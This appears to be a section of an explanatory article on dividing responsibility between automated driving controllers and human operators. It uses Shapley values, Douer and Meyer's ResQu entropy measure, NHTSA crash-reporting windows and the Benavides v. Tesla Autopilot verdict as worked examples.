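When the AI asks a reviewer for help, what the reviewer would have answered alone affects who is responsible. Suppose the AI shows the reviewer a wrong answer, and the reviewer accepts it but would have reached the right answer alone. The failure counts as avoidable, so the AI and the designer are responsible and the reviewer isn't. That seems too lenient on the reviewer if checking the answer was their job.

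### Shapley shares

The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, is commonly used to divide average success between the controllers rather than to explain a single run. A controller's share is how much it adds when the controllers join the task one at a time, averaged over every possible order.

In the first constructed example, the success rate is 0.625 with the original controller alone, 0.9 with the operator alone and 0.8625 with both. We also need the success rate with no controller, which is 0 if nothing gets done.

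| Who joins first | Original controller adds | Operator adds |
|---|---|---|
| Original controller | 0.625 | 0.2375 |
| Operator | −0.0375 | 0.9 |
| Average (Shapley share) | 0.294 | 0.569 |

The two shares add up to 0.8625, the assisted value. The original controller lowers the value when it joins second because it keeps 100 hard runs, in which it gets 60 fewer successes than the operator would have. It makes up only 22.5 of these by doing better on the easy runs it keeps.

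An evaluator who drops the overridden runs would use the biased estimate of 0.832 instead of 0.625 ("How the timing of overrides biases the estimate"). The original controller's share then rises to 0.397 and the operator's falls to 0.465. The operator appears to add only 3.1 percentage points to the original controller, instead of 23.8, so a company might conclude that it hardly needs operators.

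An error in the unaided value changes each Shapley share by half as much, because the other half of each share comes from the case in which the operator joins first. This can make a badly biased estimate look less serious. As the unaided value goes from 0.4575 to 0.9075, its no-assumption range, the original controller's share rises from 0.21 to 0.435 and the operator's falls from 0.653 to 0.428. The operator's share is therefore about three times the original controller's at the low end of the range and slightly smaller at the high end.

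The value the operator would achieve alone can be just as hard to estimate. In this example, the operator succeeds in 90% of both easy and hard runs, so the 450 runs in the log give the correct value. Real operators may do better on easy runs, which they rarely take over, so their record would understate how well they would do if they controlled every run.

The success rate assumed with no controller also affects the shares. If 20% of runs would succeed with neither controller acting, the shares fall to 0.194 and 0.469, and they add up only to the improvement over doing nothing. When success means avoiding collisions, a baseline of zero makes no sense, because a car that nobody drives is very safe.

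Schölkopf and Jin object that Shapley values can assign more blame to the agents that contribute more to a task. A controller that does most of the work has more opportunities to fail, and people may not think it deserves more blame for that. This objection is stronger for blame for a failure than for credit for a success.

### Measuring how much a person's choices depend on the system

Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, tested a measure that doesn't require anyone to estimate what would have happened otherwise. Their Responsibility Quantification model, or ResQu, applies to a person who receives a system's recommendation and then chooses an action. If $X$ is the person's action and $Y$ is the recommendation, the person's responsibility is

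$$\frac{H(X \mid Y)}{H(X)}.$$

A person's responsibility can be measured as the ratio $H(X \mid Y)/H(X)$, where $H(X)$ is the entropy of the person's actions, a measure of how hard they are to predict, and $H(X \mid Y)$ is the entropy that remains once we know the system's recommendation. The ratio is 0 if the person always follows the system and 1 if their choices are unrelated to its recommendations. Suppose the system recommends braking half the time, and the driver follows 90% of its recommendations to brake and 90% of its recommendations not to. Then $H(X) = 1$ and $H(X \mid Y) = 0.47$, so the driver's responsibility is 47%.

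In their first experiment, 60 students judged whether factory items were defective. Each item appeared as a rectangle, and defective ones tended to be longer. A red or green light showed the system's classification. The researchers made the rectangles either hard or easy to tell apart, so that the students would be right about 69% or 87% of the time by themselves. Every student did 50 practice trials and 50 scored trials with each of two systems, one that was right 69% of the time and one that was right 87%.

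Douer and Meyer compared the students' measured responsibility with the level ResQu predicts for someone who makes the best use of both sources of information.

| Student's accuracy alone | System's accuracy | Predicted responsibility | Measured responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 69% | 69% | 69% | 77% |
| 69% | 87% | 12% | 46% |
| 87% | 69% | 87% | 85% |
| 87% | 87% | 47% | 60% |

The predictions were fairly close except when less accurate students had the more accurate system. These students trusted their own judgement too much and would have done better to ignore the rectangles and follow the light. Their measured responsibility was nearly four times the predicted level, but their involvement made the results worse.

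The students' own ratings of their responsibility followed much the same pattern as the measured values, and they rated another person in the same position similarly. The task was much simpler than supervising a car, and most of the students were studying engineering, so it's unclear how well the results apply to professional operators.

The system's settings can change the person's predicted responsibility even if the system gets no better or worse at telling good items from bad. Douer and Meyer consider a version that catches 99.6% of defective items but shows a red light for 65% of good ones. For a less accurate person, the predicted responsibility rises from 12% to 73%, because the person has to decide which red lights to believe.

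ResQu measures how independent a person's choices are, which can differ greatly from how much those choices help. Someone who ignores the system and chooses by coin flip scores 100%. An operator who takes over exactly when the software asks for help scores 0%, even if every takeover prevents a crash. Douer and Meyer warn that putting a person in the loop doesn't guarantee that the person will contribute meaningfully. A low ResQu value can help identify people who merely approve what the system recommends, but it can't replace an estimate of the unaided value.

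### Counting crashes within a time window

Regulators need a rule that companies can apply without simulating every crash. Companies must report certain crashes to the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration if the automation was on at any point in the 30 seconds before the crash. The agency kept this window when it amended the reporting order in June 2025.

If a rule counts crashes in which the automation was on at any time in a set window before impact, a company can't leave out a crash because the automation switched off at the last moment. In the 2019 Florida crash that killed a pedestrian and led to *Benavides v. Tesla*, Tesla's driver-assistance system, Autopilot, switched itself off about 1.65 seconds before the collision, according to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025).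 A rule that counted only crashes with the automation on at impact would have excluded this one.

But whether a crash falls within the window doesn't depend on who caused it. If an operator takes over and steers into a wall 20 seconds later, the rule includes the crash even if the software would have driven past safely. If the software turns the wrong way into a one-way street and the operator takes over for the last 35 seconds before a head-on collision, the rule excludes the crash.

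A count of crashes within a time window can't include a crash that an operator prevented, however long the window is. Such a count would miss nearly all of the 29 simulated contacts in Waymo's 2020 study. For supervised cars, these counts help identify crashes to investigate, but they don't measure how safe the software would be alone.

### Causal share and legal fault

The driver in the *Benavides* case, George McGee, had switched on Autopilot in his Tesla Model S. Its cruise control limited the car to 45 miles per hour on that road, but he pressed the accelerator and sped up to 62. He then dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car drove through a junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two people standing nearby. Naibel Benavides Leon died, and Dillon Angulo was seriously injured.

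The car had detected the stop sign, the end of the road, the Tahoe and a pedestrian, but it gave no audible warning and did not brake. The two sides disagreed about whether pressing the accelerator had disabled the automatic braking. They agreed that McGee could have avoided the crash or made it less severe if he had been paying attention.

If McGee would have stopped in time had he been watching the road, his inattention has a Chockler–Halpern degree of responsibility of 1. The car's failure to brake also has a degree of 1 if automatic braking was still available and would have prevented the collision. If McGee's foot on the accelerator had disabled automatic braking, something else would also have had to change for the car to brake in time, so the car's degree would be lower.

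A different counterfactual question is whether the crash would have happened if the car had never had Autopilot. The victims' experts accepted that McGee might still have been distracted by his phone, and one agreed that any firm answer would be speculative. Other drivers had run the same stop sign without Autopilot. But McGee said he expected the car to stop for a parked vehicle, so he might have driven more carefully if he had known he had no such help.

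In August 2025, the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) describes McGee's distraction as a but-for cause of the crash, so a but-for cause doesn't have to carry all of the legal responsibility. The jury's percentages add up to 100, whereas two controllers can each have a degree of responsibility of 1.

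The percentages also reflect duties that the two sides had long before the crash, which a causal model of the final seconds would leave out. Before the trial, Judge Beth Bloom ruled that McGee's carelessness didn't automatically make him solely responsible, partly because he had expected Autopilot to avoid the collision. As Stempel (2025) reports in *Tesla Fails to End Florida Lawsuit Over Fatal Model S Crash*, she let the claim that Tesla had failed to warn drivers go ahead, partly because the risks might be hard to find in the manual on the car's touchscreen. According to the court's order, the system had locked McGee out for inattention 23 times in three months, and Tesla had not significantly restricted his use of it.

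The amount each party pays also depends on other legal rules. Reuters (2025) reported that the jury set compensation at $129 million, and Tesla's 33% share was about $42.6 million. McGee was not a defendant in the case and won't pay his 67%. The jury also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter. Tesla therefore owes nearly three-quarters of the total award, although the jury found it one-third responsible.

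In February 2026, Judge Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, writing that the trial evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla has appealed, and blames the crash on McGee's recklessness rather than any defect in the car (Curley, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*, 2026). The victims' side argues that McGee was misled about Autopilot's safety and that defects in the car led to the crash (Curley, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*, 2026). If the appeal court sets the verdict aside, Tesla's legal liability could disappear without any new evidence about what the car would have done.
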